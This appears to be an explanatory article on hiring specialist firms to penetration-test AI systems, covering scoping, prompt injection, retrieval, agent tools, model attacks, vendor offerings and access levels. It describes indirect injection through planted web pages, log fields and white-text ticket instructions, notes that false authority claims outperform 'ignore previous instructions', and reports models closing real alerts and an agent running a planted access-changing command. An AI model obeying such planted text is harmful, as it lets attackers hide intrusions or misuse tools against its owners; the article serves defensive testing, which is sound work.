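# Outsourcing AI and machine-learning penetration testing to specialist security firms

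## What an AI penetration test is and who can carry it out

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, carried out within limits that the owner and the testers agree beforehand. The testers then report which weaknesses they exploited and what a real attacker could have done with them. The UK government's skill definition *Penetration testing* gives the purpose as "gaining assurance in the security of an IT system" with the tools and techniques an adversary might use. An AI penetration test does the same for a system whose behaviour depends on a learned model, a program that bases its responses on patterns in training data rather than on rules written by a programmer. The test covers the ways an attacker could steer the model, as well as the software and machines around it. Some organisations do this work themselves, and others hire a specialist firm.

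Most of what a tester examines in an AI system is ordinary software. In a bank's customer-service assistant, for example, the model is a large file of numbers (the weights) that a developer produced by training on examples (the training data). Application code around the model collects the customer's question, adds the bank's standing instructions, sends both to the model and returns the reply. Often the code also sends documents, such as the current fee schedule, for the model to use in its reply. If the assistant can look up an account or issue a refund, it does so through tools, which are other programs it can run. An AI system that acts through tools is usually called an agent. Hosting the system adds servers, accounts, passwords and access keys. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) similarly describe chatbots, self-driving cars and agents as one or more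 models inside many layers of traditional software. They point out that attackers target the weakest layer, whether or not it counts as AI.

An ordinary engagement begins with an agreement on scope, which sets what the testers may attack, by which methods, when, and at what point they must stop. *The seven phases of a penetration test*, from the security firm NCC Group, describes a scoping call in which client and vendor discuss what the test includes and how large and complex the system is. A separate test environment helps because security testing carries some risk of its own. The two sides also need a threat model, which describes who the imagined attacker is, what that person can reach and what they want. The testers then attack the system and keep evidence of what worked.

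The testers' report lists findings, each with a description of the weakness, the evidence for it, a severity rating and a proposed fix. NIST (2008), the American standards institute, stressed sound planning, careful analysis of findings and regular reporting in the summary of its technical guide to security testing. CREST's *Penetration Testing Guide* (2022), from a body that accredits testing firms, has a part on follow-up after the report, which covers the root causes of weaknesses as well as the weaknesses themselves. After the owner applies a fix, the testers can carry out a retest, repeating the attack to see whether it still works.

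### The 2026 definition and four cases

Success in a conventional penetration test is fairly easy to recognise because the tester has, for example, gained an administrator's account or read a restricted file. An attacker on an AI system can sometimes get what they want without such access, by putting the right words where the model will process them. Existing guidance covers how to run tests and catalogues the techniques attackers use on models, but according to *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, July 2026), it does not settle whether such an attack counts as penetration. The paper proposes that an attacker penetrates an AI system by inducing model-governed behaviour that violates an operational objective, provided they do so by a feasible route and under an explicit threat model.

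In that definition, an operational objective is an outcome or constraint that the system should preserve under attack as well as in normal use. It has to be specific enough to test, such as a rule that nobody may close a serious alert without a human analyst's confirmation. "The assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague. Model-governed behaviour includes the model's output and whatever follows from it, such as a ranking, a refund or a change to a ticket. A route is "feasible" if it is open to the attacker described in the threat model. Altering the model's weights is feasible for an attacker who has broken into the place where they are stored, but not for one who is supposed to be a member of the public typing into a chat window.

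Four cases show where the line falls.

Suppose a tester steals an engineer's password and uses it to rewrite the documents that the bank's assistant retrieves, so that customers get false account details for their payments. This is penetration by any definition. If the tester instead uses the password only to copy the customer database, no model behaves differently, and the definition given by Allahbakhsh and colleagues, read literally, does not cover the theft. They clearly intend to cover it, since they treat conventional penetration as a special case of their own and say that data theft remains fully covered because compromising a resource can induce "behavior or state changes". But their formal definition includes only behaviour. The simplest repair, which would require little change to their argument, is to use two criteria, so that a tester succeeds either by compromising a resource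 in the ordinary way or by inducing behaviour that defeats an objective.

If a customer asks about overdraft charges and the bank's assistant spontaneously gives the wrong figure, the error belongs to quality assurance. It may cost the bank money and require an apology, but nobody attacked the assistant. Models make such errors for many reasons that involve no adversary, such as noise, ambiguity and limited training data. The same wrong figure would become a penetration finding if the tester could show that an outsider can produce it on purpose and that it violates a stated objective about fees.

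A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its own restrictions. For example, a tester might talk the bank's assistant into writing a limerick about pirates, although its instructions confine it to banking. This case involves an adversary, a feasible route and induced behaviour, but no violated objective. Allahbakhsh and colleagues call this a behavioural susceptibility, which may deserve monitoring or more testing but falls short of penetration. Whether the limerick counts as a penetration depends entirely on the objectives the owner wrote down before the test. A bank that had listed "never speaks off-topic under our name" as an operational objective would have to record it as one. This is a weakness of the approach, or at least a burden on the owner, because an owner who lists few objectives will get few findings.

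The definition was written with the last case in mind. A security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's alerts for signs of intrusion, uses an AI assistant to summarise alerts, look up background on the web, recommend a severity and prepare serious alerts for a human analyst. The attacker has no password, cannot see the assistant's instructions and has no direct access to the model, but can register a domain and publish a page that resembles a software-update notice, with text telling automated systems to treat related alerts as false positives. The assistant retrieves the page while investigating the attacker's intrusion. If it treats the text as an instruction rather than as evidence, it downgrades the alert, and the analyst may never review it. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when, as here, the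 attacker plants the text in content that the model reads later.

In this example, every server remains intact, but the assistant does not escalate the intrusion. The attacker seems to have achieved something a penetration test should detect. To prove this, a tester would first run the alert without the planted page to confirm that the assistant escalates it, then run it many times with the page, because model outputs vary between runs. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the attack achieves its goal. Allahbakhsh and colleagues present the case as a worked illustration and report no trials of it, so it establishes what would count as penetration but not how often such an attack succeeds.

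### Scans, red teaming, capability evaluations and audits

Several other services look like penetration testing, and the vulnerability scan is the easiest to confuse with it. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for businesses that handle payment cards, defines a scan in *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) as "a process for identifying security weaknesses and flaws in systems and software". Holloway and Bloomfield, two managers at the council, explain in *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS* that a penetration test is not a scan because it attempts to exploit what it finds. To pass the scans that the council requires for internet-facing systems, a business must fix every weakness that scores above 3.9 on a common ten-point severity scale. The planted web page has no such score. Scanners look mainly for software defects and known patterns, while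 the page reaches the assistant through a channel that is working as designed.

AI red teaming is harder to separate from penetration testing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to war games that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. Computer security specialists borrowed the term for exercises that imitate a realistic attacker, and AI developers later adopted it more loosely. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported on a workshop whose participants generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods and also agreed that it has no established best practices. In a typical exercise, testers receive a list of things the model must not do and keep prompting until it does one of them. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the aim as a comprehensive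 view of a system's "harm surface", which includes abusive or dangerous text as well as anything worth stealing. Majumdar and colleagues define red teaming more broadly, as an exercise in critical thinking that should question a project's assumptions before anyone builds it, and they treat penetration testing as one narrow technique within it.

The two traditions have also developed separately. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported a pre-engagement stage, where a security team would settle its rules, or any scanning or vulnerability analysis. Commercial testers may well do more than the published papers record. Still, the findings suggest that a buyer who hires a firm from either tradition risks getting a thorough attack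 on the servers that ignores the model, or the reverse. Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a branch of cyber red teaming. Others hold that AI is fundamentally different from software and needs separate institutions, with their own rules for reporting flaws.

Under a usable test from Allahbakhsh and colleagues, a red-team scenario becomes a penetration-test finding once testers establish a feasible route for an attacker and connect the induced behaviour to a violated objective. The downgraded alert meets this test, but the pirate limerick remains a red-team result.

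A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. CSET found that people often use "red teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. However, capability elicitation can test the model as an attacker, while red teaming can test it as a target. An evaluator might measure whether a model can write a working attack on somebody else's server, but a bank would learn almost nothing from the result about whether an outsider can turn the bank's own assistant against it.

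*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a qualified party's examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An auditor may use penetration-test reports as evidence, but may also complete an audit without anyone attacking a system. The paper also distinguishes evaluation, which measures or characterises a system's properties, from verification, which confirms one specific claim. By these definitions, most of a penetration test is evaluation. A retest is closer to verification because it checks the claim that a fix works.

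### First, second and third parties

How much weight a reader can give the result depends partly on who did the testing. Testing is usually called first-party when the owner's staff do it, second-party when the owner pays a contractor to do it, and third-party when someone independent of the owner does it, such as a regulator, an academic or a journalist. Any of these testers might see only the system's inputs and outputs (black-box access), some of its internals (grey-box) or everything, including the weights (white-box).

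Under this scheme, a hired specialist is a second party, even if its offices and staff are entirely separate from the client's. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, uses this division and classes the big consulting companies and specialist audit firms as second parties. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise matches the three labels to in-house, contracted and independent evaluation.

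The industry commonly uses "third-party" for any outside firm, paid or not. So does official guidance. *Penetration testing* (2016), a guide for digital services on the UK government's website, refers teams that are unsure what to test to a security expert in their organisation or "a qualified third party". Usage also varies in the research literature. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external" for auditors the organisation hires and "third-party" only for those it does not. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, follow an older auditing convention in which the second party is the other side of a contract, for instance a public body checking a product it is buying. Their example of a third-party audit is the human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, for which Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility. Under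 the contract-based scheme, that was second-party work. Brundage and colleagues also use "third-party" where the audited company may be paying, though they want the field to explore other ways of funding auditors.

Raji and colleagues admit that the terms are uncertain and take this as a reason to look at the actual arrangements. That is sound advice for anyone who reads "third-party tested" in a supplier's brochure, because the phrase may mean only that the supplier paid an outside firm. Whether the payment affects the findings is a separate question. The labels also depend on whose point of view is taken. If the bank rents its model from a developer and hires a firm to attack the finished assistant, the firm is a second party to the bank but may have no contract with the developer.

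### An early commercial offer

On 8 August 2023 NetSPI (2023), a security-testing company based in Minneapolis, launched ML/AI Pentesting, a service aimed mainly at large language models. It combined finding, analysing and fixing vulnerabilities in machine-learning systems with security advice from the first idea to implementation. Customers could expect tests of their applications, cloud and networks, an evaluation of their defences against major attacks, guidance on building a robust development and training pipeline, and reports with repair instructions.

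NetSPI called the service "first-of-its-kind", but its announcement included no comparison with competitors. The trade site Help Net Security carried most of the announcement in *NetSPI launches ML/AI Pentesting solution to help organizations build more secure models* but left the phrase out. NetSPI has since used the phrase again for AI Findings Validation, part of its "AI-powered" continuous pentesting. In that service, AI is the tester's tool, and the target may be a web application with no model in it. A buyer looking for an "AI pentest" therefore has to find out whether the service tests AI or uses AI to do the testing.

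In the 2023 launch, NetSPI also promised "a dedicated partner through ideation, development, training, implementation, and real-world deployment", which is much more than a test. A penetration test needs something to attack, and at the ideation stage there may be only a diagram. At that point the firm can sell advice on the design, including what the system should connect to and what an attacker might want from it. This advice may be worth more than a later test because changing a diagram costs little, but it provides no evidence of whether an attack would succeed. NetSPI sold both services as pentesting, so a customer who signs up for every stage needs to know which one it is getting at each stage.

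## What an outside engagement tests

Once there is a working system to attack, the client and the testers have to agree which parts of it to test. For the bank's assistant, these could include anything from the cloud account that hosts it to the packages its programmers downloaded. An attacker wants something different from each part, and the testers need different help from the bank to check whether the attacker could get it.

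### Servers and application code

An attacker who targets the hosting usually wants what any intruder wants, such as data or a foothold for the next step. With an AI system, the attacker may also want the access key that the bank's software uses to call a rented model, or the model's weights if the bank keeps them itself. Computing time is also a target because models are expensive to run. Bishop Fox's *AI & LLM Security Testing*, the data sheet of a security-testing firm, lists the usual cloud tests for exposed storage and accounts with too many rights, along with attempts to run up the client's bill. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a nonprofit foundation for software security, adds a check of whether an agent under attack can suppress or alter the logs of its actions.

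For this work, the testers need architecture diagrams, test credentials and a list of the cloud accounts in scope. The evidence is conventional, such as a file they read or a privilege they gained. One demonstration is normally enough, because repeating the steps should give the same result. To prove that an attacker could inflate the client's bill, they must show that usage passed the limit and that no cap or alarm stopped it.

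The application around the model has the same weaknesses as any web application. A customer might, for example, see someone else's account by changing a number in the page address. The model adds another weakness if the application trusts its output. If the bank's website displays replies as web content without cleaning them first, an attacker who can influence a reply could run a script in another customer's browser. Testers can check for this without manipulating the model, by feeding the display code the kind of output a manipulated model might produce. They need logins for at least two test customers, and source code helps. The evidence is a script that runs or a record that the wrong customer can read. According to Kroll's *Our AI Security Testing and AI Penetration Testing Approach*, the consulting firm tests every language model as part of a web application penetration test, so that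 a flaw elsewhere in the application does not expose the model.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

What an attacker gains from prompt injection depends on the system. An attacker might get another customer's details or an undeserved refund from the bank's assistant, or get a car dealer's chatbot to offer a price that the dealer then has to dispute.

OWASP describes a test procedure that starts from a collection of known attacks. The testers drop those whose success the client would accept, tailor the rest to the business, and pair each attack with a way of detecting success. If an attack asks for somebody's phone number, searching the reply for digits may be enough. If it aims to trigger an action, they monitor the tools rather than the text. The attacks should go through the same interface that customers use, with the filters switched on and the production versions of the model,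 prompts, tools and permissions. For indirect injection, the attack text must arrive the way untrusted content would, for instance inside an uploaded PDF. The testers then vary the wording to see how easily the attacks get past the filters, and repeat the runs. They also send harmless requests to check that the filters don't block legitimate use.

The client therefore has to supply a faithful copy of the live system, a way to plant content in it, and a list of the outputs and actions it cannot accept. In return it should get a success rate backed by transcripts. Somebody should read those transcripts, because automated verdicts can be wrong. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes an automated jailbreak test of 25 cases in which a second language model judged whether each attack had worked. The judge was right 92% of the time, so about two verdicts in every run of 25 would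 be wrong. A firm that copies such verdicts into its report unchecked will probably include a false finding or leave out a real one.

The choice of attacks matters even more. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested attacks on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which they used to label security logs. Attackers can write to many log fields because a server records whatever a visitor sends. The researchers appended each type of attack text to 120 malicious log entries. Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions never got an entry labelled benign. False claims of authority, such as a statement that a security administrator had already cleared the entry, succeeded on 82 of the 120 (68%) when the model had no special defences. A tester who tried only the blunt commands would have reported that the system resisted injection.

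In the same experiment, the success rate depended heavily on what the testers counted as success. When the task was to summarise the log, text that imitated the end of the record and a final verdict led the summary to leave out the attack, play it down or call for no action in 96% of cases. The text almost never produced an explicit benign label, so a detector that looked only for that label would have recorded a success rate of zero.

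Pandey and Bhujang used synthetic logs and a single older model, so their percentages do not carry over to other systems. The pattern seems to hold for newer models, though. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) had language models sort security alerts from a simulated company. Stock instruction phrases changed the verdict on one case for the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and on none for Gemini 4. Plausible cover stories, such as a ticket number in the field where a user justifies an action, worked better. The prompt included an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data, but this did not help much because the cover stories worked as false evidence rather than as instructions.

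### Retrieved documents

Many assistants look up documents before they answer. An attacker may want to read documents meant for someone else or change the answers other people get. If the bank's assistant draws on a staff wiki, anyone who can edit the wiki can influence what customers hear about fees.

OWASP recommends testing the document search separately from the chat. The testers put a marked document into the system by a route a real attacker could use, such as a wiki edit or a ticket comment. They confirm that the search returns it, then check whether the model acts on it. Pasting the text directly into a prompt would not show whether the document could reach the model. They should also try documents that match a question poorly, since search systems sometimes return unexpected passages.

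Testers check confidentiality by querying the search index directly with different users' credentials and comparing the results with the permissions in the original system. Under OWASP's standard, the index fails if it returns a passage the user isn't allowed to see, even if the model then doesn't use it. Testers also forge a document's author or date to see whether the system treats it as more reliable, and delete documents to check that they also disappear from the index and any stored copies. Search indexes often store passages as lists of numbers called embeddings, so testers try to reconstruct the original text from them to see what a stolen backup would reveal.

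These tests require an inventory of every source that feeds the index, accounts with different access levels, and permission to plant documents. Testers can show a leak with the leaked passage itself, and a changed answer by comparing answers from before and after they planted the document. OWASP also treats any untested source as a finding. That is a good rule to put in a contract, because a client who sees no findings about the wiki may otherwise assume that the testers examined it.

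### Tools, permissions and memory in agents

An agent has permission to act on its owner's behalf, and an attacker can try to trick it into misusing that permission. For example, an attacker who can get an assistant to issue a refund doesn't need to steal the refund system's password. Security specialists call this the confused-deputy problem.

Testers need separate tests for whether an attacker can get the model to request a forbidden action and whether the system would carry out the request. For the second, OWASP recommends leaving the model out and sending crafted requests straight to the software that controls access to the tools. Suppose the bank's standing instructions forbid refunds above £50, but the refund service would accept a request for £5,000. That is a finding even if the model always refuses in conversation, because an attacker who gets around the instructions could still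 obtain the larger refund.

A restriction that holds in the first exchange of a conversation may fail by the tenth, so OWASP calls for separate tests of single messages and longer sequences. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, testers check whether text planted in one session changes what the agent does in another. They can also test the people who approve the agent's actions, for example by checking whether a stream of urgent requests wears down a reviewer. A summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* says tests must cover the full chain of actions, not just the model's outputs. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a seller's list of what it tests, includes instructions hidden in files, tickets and emails, and leaks of memory, access keys or another client's data.

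The client has to list every tool with its permissions and provide a test environment where refunds move no money and emails reach nobody. It also has to hand over the tool logs, because the best evidence is a record of what the agent did. *LogJack* (2026), a study of agents that read cloud logs to fix faults, shows how to collect such evidence. It counted a hijack only if the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted text word for word. It also ran each model 50 times per condition on harmless logs to measure how often the agent issued dangerous commands without an attack. One model, Devstral 2, ran a planted command that changed access rights in all five trials, and its output cited the resolution documented in the logs as the reason.

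### The model and its training data

Some attacks target the model itself. In an evasion attack, someone slightly alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, such as making a fraud detector approve a purchase on a stolen card. Testers first determine which changes the attacker could actually make. For example, a person standing in front of a low-resolution camera cannot control individual pixels. The testers then search for inputs that are both feasible and harmful. They use the model's internal parameters if the attacker they are simulating could have them, and only its outputs otherwise.

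OWASP illustrates the method with a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The testers think an attacker is very unlikely to be able to steal the parameters, so they work from the outputs alone and find no attack that is both feasible and harmful. However, a database of horse photographs with ages is available, and the imagined attacker is a machine-learning expert with several days to spare. The testers therefore train their own copy of the model on that database, find altered images that fool the copy, and try them on the real model. Some work, and one would cause unacceptable harm, so the system fails the test. The client has to provide samples of normal input, say which errors matter and agree to a limit on effort. The evidence is an input that an attacker could plausibly produce and the harmful output it causes.

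In an extraction attack, the attacker queries the model until they can train a substitute, either to avoid paying for the original or to prepare attacks in private. A tester can do the same within an agreed number of queries, then measure how often the substitute agrees with the original and whether anyone noticed the traffic. In an inference attack, the attacker tries to learn about the training data, for example whether it included a particular person's record. To test for this, the client can supply some records that were used in training and some that were not. If the tester can tell them apart more often than chance would predict, the model is leaking information about its training data.

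In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data so that the developer trains a flaw into the model. Testers can check part of this risk with an ordinary access test on the systems that store the data and the finished model. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a broader guide to AI threats, lists poisoning through the development environment and the supply chain, alongside theft of the data, parameters and source code. It is harder to establish whether poisoned data would change the model. The convincing way is to train one copy on clean data and another on data that includes harmless marked examples, then compare them. This may take an afternoon for a small fraud detector, but hardly any client will pay for it for a large language model. Some firms collect information instead. Kroll has clients complete a survey about the model, its training data and the parts that testers cannot reach.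 This helps the testers plan, but the answers are the client's own statements, and a report should not present them as test results.

### Models and packages from suppliers

An attacker can also get into a system through a model file or software package that its owner downloads to build it. A tester's checklist on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish articles, includes outdated machine-learning packages, models downloaded without an integrity check, and training sets from unverified sources. Its main example is a flaw in LangChain, a popular package for building applications on language models. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity and let an attacker extract secrets and run code through the package's normal operations.

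Testers need an inventory of the models and packages in use, with version numbers. They compare it with lists of known flaws and check downloaded files against the publisher's hashes. A scanner can detect an outdated version, so the testers also have to show that an attacker can reach the flaw in the application being tested.

Most of these checks are impossible if the bank rents its model over the internet. In *AI pentest scoping playbook*, devansh points out that a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic cannot test the training pipeline or examine the weights, so the testers see only what the provider's interface exposes. A blog post from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says that established providers take responsibility for securing their side. Similarly, Anvil Secure's *How We Test AI* says that the firm tests the client's configuration of the model and the client's own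 software, but not the provider's infrastructure. This division of work is sensible, although it leaves the bank relying on whatever the provider has tested. The bank should still test how the rented model behaves with the bank's own instructions, documents and tools, because the provider has never seen that combination.

### From an objective to a finding

Testers need to know what would count as a failure as well as which targets to test. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose a six-step workflow for defining failures and apply it to a security assistant that an attacker misleads with a planted web page.

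1. **Objectives.** The owner states what must hold under attack. Here, neither the assistant nor anyone else may downgrade, close or leave out a serious incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.
2. **Behaviours.** The testers list everything the assistant does that could break this rule. It writes summaries, selects evidence, recommends a severity, updates tickets and suggests which response to start.
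3. **Influence surfaces.** They list what the attacker can write to. Besides web pages, that includes email headers, filenames and many log fields.
4. **Failure criteria.** Before any attack, the two sides agree what counts. The assistant fails if it puts a serious incident below the threshold for escalation, omits signs of intrusion from its summary, recommends closure against the evidence, starts the wrong response, or presents the attacker's text as an authoritative reason to relax. A clumsy sentence in a summary is not a failure.
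5. **Scenarios.** For each of the repeated runs, with and without the planted text, the testers record the model and prompt versions, the documents retrieved, the tool permissions, the output and the final state of the ticket.
6. **Evidence.** The report connects the attacker's action to the broken objective. Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject "the model was fooled" as too vague for a finding.

The workflow has five possible results: a confirmed penetration, a behavioural susceptibility, an ordinary model error, an attack that works only under a particular configuration, or no failure in the tested scenarios. I think clients are most likely to skimp on step four, which determines the quality of the whole test.

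This example has no numbers, but Canale's experiment measured a closely related attack in a simulated company. A language model read each alert and the events behind it, and could close the alert as benign. An automated attacker wrote cover stories into fields that an intruder would control. The table presents the result under the headings that Allahbakhsh and colleagues require. Canale gave no severity rating, so the one in the table is an illustration.

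| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An intruder already active on the company's systems, who can choose the text of some log fields but cannot reach the model or its instructions |
| Objective | The model must not close an alert that shows a real attack |
| Influence surface | The path and command line of the intruder's program, the reason typed to justify an action, and the browser's identification text |
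| Scenario | The intruder writes an innocent explanation into these fields, with up to four attempts per case |
| Induced behaviour | The model answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, which closes the alert |
| Violation | No analyst sees the closed alert |
| Trials and success rate | Without planted text, the model closed 4 of 28 attack cases. With it, the model closed 17% of the other 24, which is four cases, all at the first attempt |
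| Configuration | Gemini 4 at low reasoning effort and temperature 0, November 2026; up to 25 events per alert, plus identity records; instructions to treat every field as untrusted data |
| Impact and severity | High: an intrusion can continue unseen, and the attacker needs no special access to the assistant |
| Fix and retest | Let the model close an alert only at a confidence of at least 0.9 and a risk score below 0.9. With this limit, the attacker's success rate fell to 8% |

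In the run without planted text, the model closed four real attacks, and the attacker's text added four more. The first four are a quality problem that the owner should fix, but a report that counted all eight as successful injections would double the attack's apparent effect. With only 24 cases and four successes, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 7% and 36%.

The simulated attacker saw each verdict before trying again, which a real intruder usually could not do, but this did not affect the Gemini 4 results because every success came at the first attempt. A more serious weakness is that Gemini 4 does not always give the same answer to the same input, even at temperature 0, so a commissioned test should repeat each case several times. Many AI findings should also not be described as "fixed" after a retest. In this one, limiting the model's authority only cut the attack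 success rate by roughly half.

### What firms offer for sale

Published service descriptions show which of these tests a client can expect by default. The three below come from Bishop Fox, Snyk (*AI/LLM Penetration Testing Service Description*), and NetSPI (*AI/ML Penetration Testing*, a data sheet from the year the company launched its service).

| Test | Bishop Fox | Snyk | NetSPI (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
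| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Standard | Standard | Under input validation |
| Web application and interfaces | Standard | Standard | Standard |
| Cloud and servers | Optional | Standard | Standard |
| Document retrieval | Not named | Standard | Not named |
| Tools and integrations | Standard | Standard | Standard |
| Evasion, extraction, inference | Extraction, if the client raises it | Extraction | All three |
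| Poisoning of training data | Optional | Not named | Standard |
| Development and release pipeline | Optional | Standard | Standard |
| Bias in outputs | Not named | Not named | Standard |
| Phishing of staff, incident drills | Optional | Not named | Not named |
| Retest | Optional | Included | Not named |

NetSPI's older sheet centres on the model and how its owner trained it. The other two centre on the application, probably because many clients now rent a model and have no training process to examine. Snyk asks for information about training data sources only "if applicable and in scope". A bank that trains its own fraud detector should check that the service covers training, because one designed around chatbots may not.

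Outside engagements largely leave out bias and factual accuracy. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, whose first version dates to November 2025 (Srivastava, *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*), has 32 tests, including tests for biased content, invented facts and users' excessive reliance on the system. Neither Bishop Fox nor Snyk lists tests for any of these three problems. That is defensible for a security test, but a client who orders an "AI pentest" to find out whether the assistant's answers are accurate will be disappointed. An engagement can also easily miss staff procedures. Bishop Fox sells phishing of technical staff and practice drills as extras, although an employee who gives away a password can compromise a system that the testers found secure.

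An engagement can include a long list of standard tests and still examine a system only superficially. For a single agent or a small group of agents, Snyk allows four or nine days to test five layers, from the model's behaviour to the servers, so a four-day test leaves less than a day for each layer. Before testing begins, the client must provide a stable test environment, credentials, documentation and technical staff who can answer questions. Bishop Fox reviews its test plan with the client after about a tenth of the fieldwork, which lets them move time to the parts that look weak.

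These three documents show what firms sell, but none gives figures for how many known weaknesses the firm's testers find. A list of tactics also may not amount to a good test. Bishop Fox's sheet, for example, includes "ignore previous instructions" jailbreaks among its representative tactics, but this kind of attack failed every time in Pandey and Bhujang's labelling tests. The same line also lists role confusion, which is closer to the false claims of authority that worked.

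### When the scope is only the chat window

Suppose the bank's assistant also reads complaint emails and can issue refunds, but the bank hires testers to attack only the chat window. They spend nine days trying to talk the assistant into a refund, fail, and report no serious findings. The report may be accurate, but an attacker could still email instructions to the assistant. The testers also had no reason to check whether the refund service would reject an excessive request from the assistant.

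In an OWASP example of this kind, an attacker hides instructions in a support ticket, using white text on a white background. The instructions tell the assistant to fetch a password and put it in the reply. To detect the attack, testers have to watch for a call to the password tool followed by any action that sends data outside. A scope limited to the chat window excludes the whole attack because it covers neither the ticket nor the tools.

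Testing only the model can also overstate the danger, rather than understate it as the chat-window test does for the bank. When Canale let Gemini 4 judge every alert, 12 of the 39 attacks found by earlier detection stages vanished from the analysts' queue, even though no attacker was trying to influence the model. Such a test would have overstated the danger in a complete system where fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. There, only 25 of 127 detected attacks depended on the model's verdict and none vanished, though four of 23 did on fresh simulated data.

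For this reason, Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the authorisation to name behaviours as well as machines. It should state whether the testers may plant documents, create false tickets or trigger real tool calls, and which of the system's decisions they may try to change. The bank would write "the assistant must not issue a refund that the rules forbid" into the scope and let the testers try every route by which an outsider's words can reach the assistant.

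## What the testers may see, touch and disclose

The authorisation specifies which of the assistant's behaviours the testers may try to change. The bank must also decide how much of the assistant's workings to show them, and it can permit attacks only on what it owns.

### Levels of access

A black-box tester sees only what a customer at the bank's chat window sees. A grey-box tester might also get the assistant's standing instructions, its tool logs or the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Brundage and colleagues define white-box access as full visibility into the model's weights, architecture, training data and other internal components. Their January 2026 paper on audits of the most advanced AI developers treats black-box access with generous query limits as the minimum. For greater assurance, they expect auditors to need the weights, the values the model computes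 as it works, or the ability to train the model further.

Query limits can determine how good a black-box test is. Suppose the chat window locks an account after 20 messages and the bank gives its testers two accounts. They can send 40 messages, while a criminal with 500 fake accounts can send 10,000. The bank should lift the limit for the main test and check separately whether the lock works.

The main drawback of black-box testing is that testers often cannot tell why an attack failed. If the assistant doesn't reveal another customer's address, the document search may not have returned the record, or it may have returned the record and the model left the address out of its answer. In the second case, a different wording might extract the address. The logs would show which happened, but a black-box tester doesn't have them.

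Testers who have the model's weights can calculate how each small change to an input would change the output, which lets them search directly for an input that fools the model. They can also retrain a copy to see how easily they can remove its restrictions, which matters if an attacker could steal the weights.

| Access | Attacks the testers can try | What they cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Jailbreaks, prompt injection through public channels, extraction by repeated queries, evasion attacks developed on a substitute model | Why an attack failed, or whether a hidden control stopped it |
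| Grey-box, with instructions, logs and test credentials | The same, plus direct attacks on document search and tool permissions, and injections tailored to the real instructions | Whether the model resists attacks calculated from its weights |
| White-box, without the training data | The same, plus inputs calculated from the weights, and retraining to remove restrictions | Whether an outsider could ever mount these attacks; whether someone altered the training data |
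| Training data and its change records | The same, plus searches for tampered or sensitive records, and more exact tests of what the model reveals about them | What a tampered record did to the model, unless the testers can train a clean copy for comparison |

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to test versions of a system without its safeguards, to learn what would happen if those safeguards failed. The bank could have its testers run the same attacks with the output filter on and then off. If an attack fails only when the filter is on, the bank knows that no other safeguard stops it.

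Documents show testers where to look. The paper lists incident reports, internal risk assessments, decision logs, approval emails and user complaints among the useful records. A complaint from a customer who received somebody else's balance could save the testers days of guessing. Interviews help where nobody wrote a procedure down. But the client chooses what to hand over, so for the highest levels of assurance the paper recommends randomly sampling the logs and comparing public documents with private ones. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion. That would be harsh in a penetration test, where the client may just have a small budget, but the report should still list every refusal.

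Black-box testing, which clients may prefer for its realism, only partly resembles a real attack, because a criminal can spend months learning how the assistant works and hired testers usually have days. Showing testers the assistant's standing instructions at the start makes up for some of the difference. Deeper access can turn up attacks that fail in practice. A tester with the model's weights might calculate a string of nonsense characters that makes the assistant approve any refund, but the bank still needs to know whether the string works when a customer types it into the live system. A sensible order is for testers to look for weaknesses with all the access the client can give, then try to reproduce each one with only the access that the threat model gives an attacker. Any weakness they cannot reproduce that way can stay in the report as a warning of what an attacker could do with leaked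 information.

### Permission from the model's owner

If the bank rents its model, it has no weights to show testers and cannot permit an attack on the provider's servers. In Britain, as in most countries, it is a crime to access a computer without the consent of somebody entitled to give it, and the bank can consent only for its own accounts, instructions, documents and software. The assistant may also depend on a cloud host, another company's refund service and a hosted staff wiki, and each of those companies decides what testers may do to its systems.

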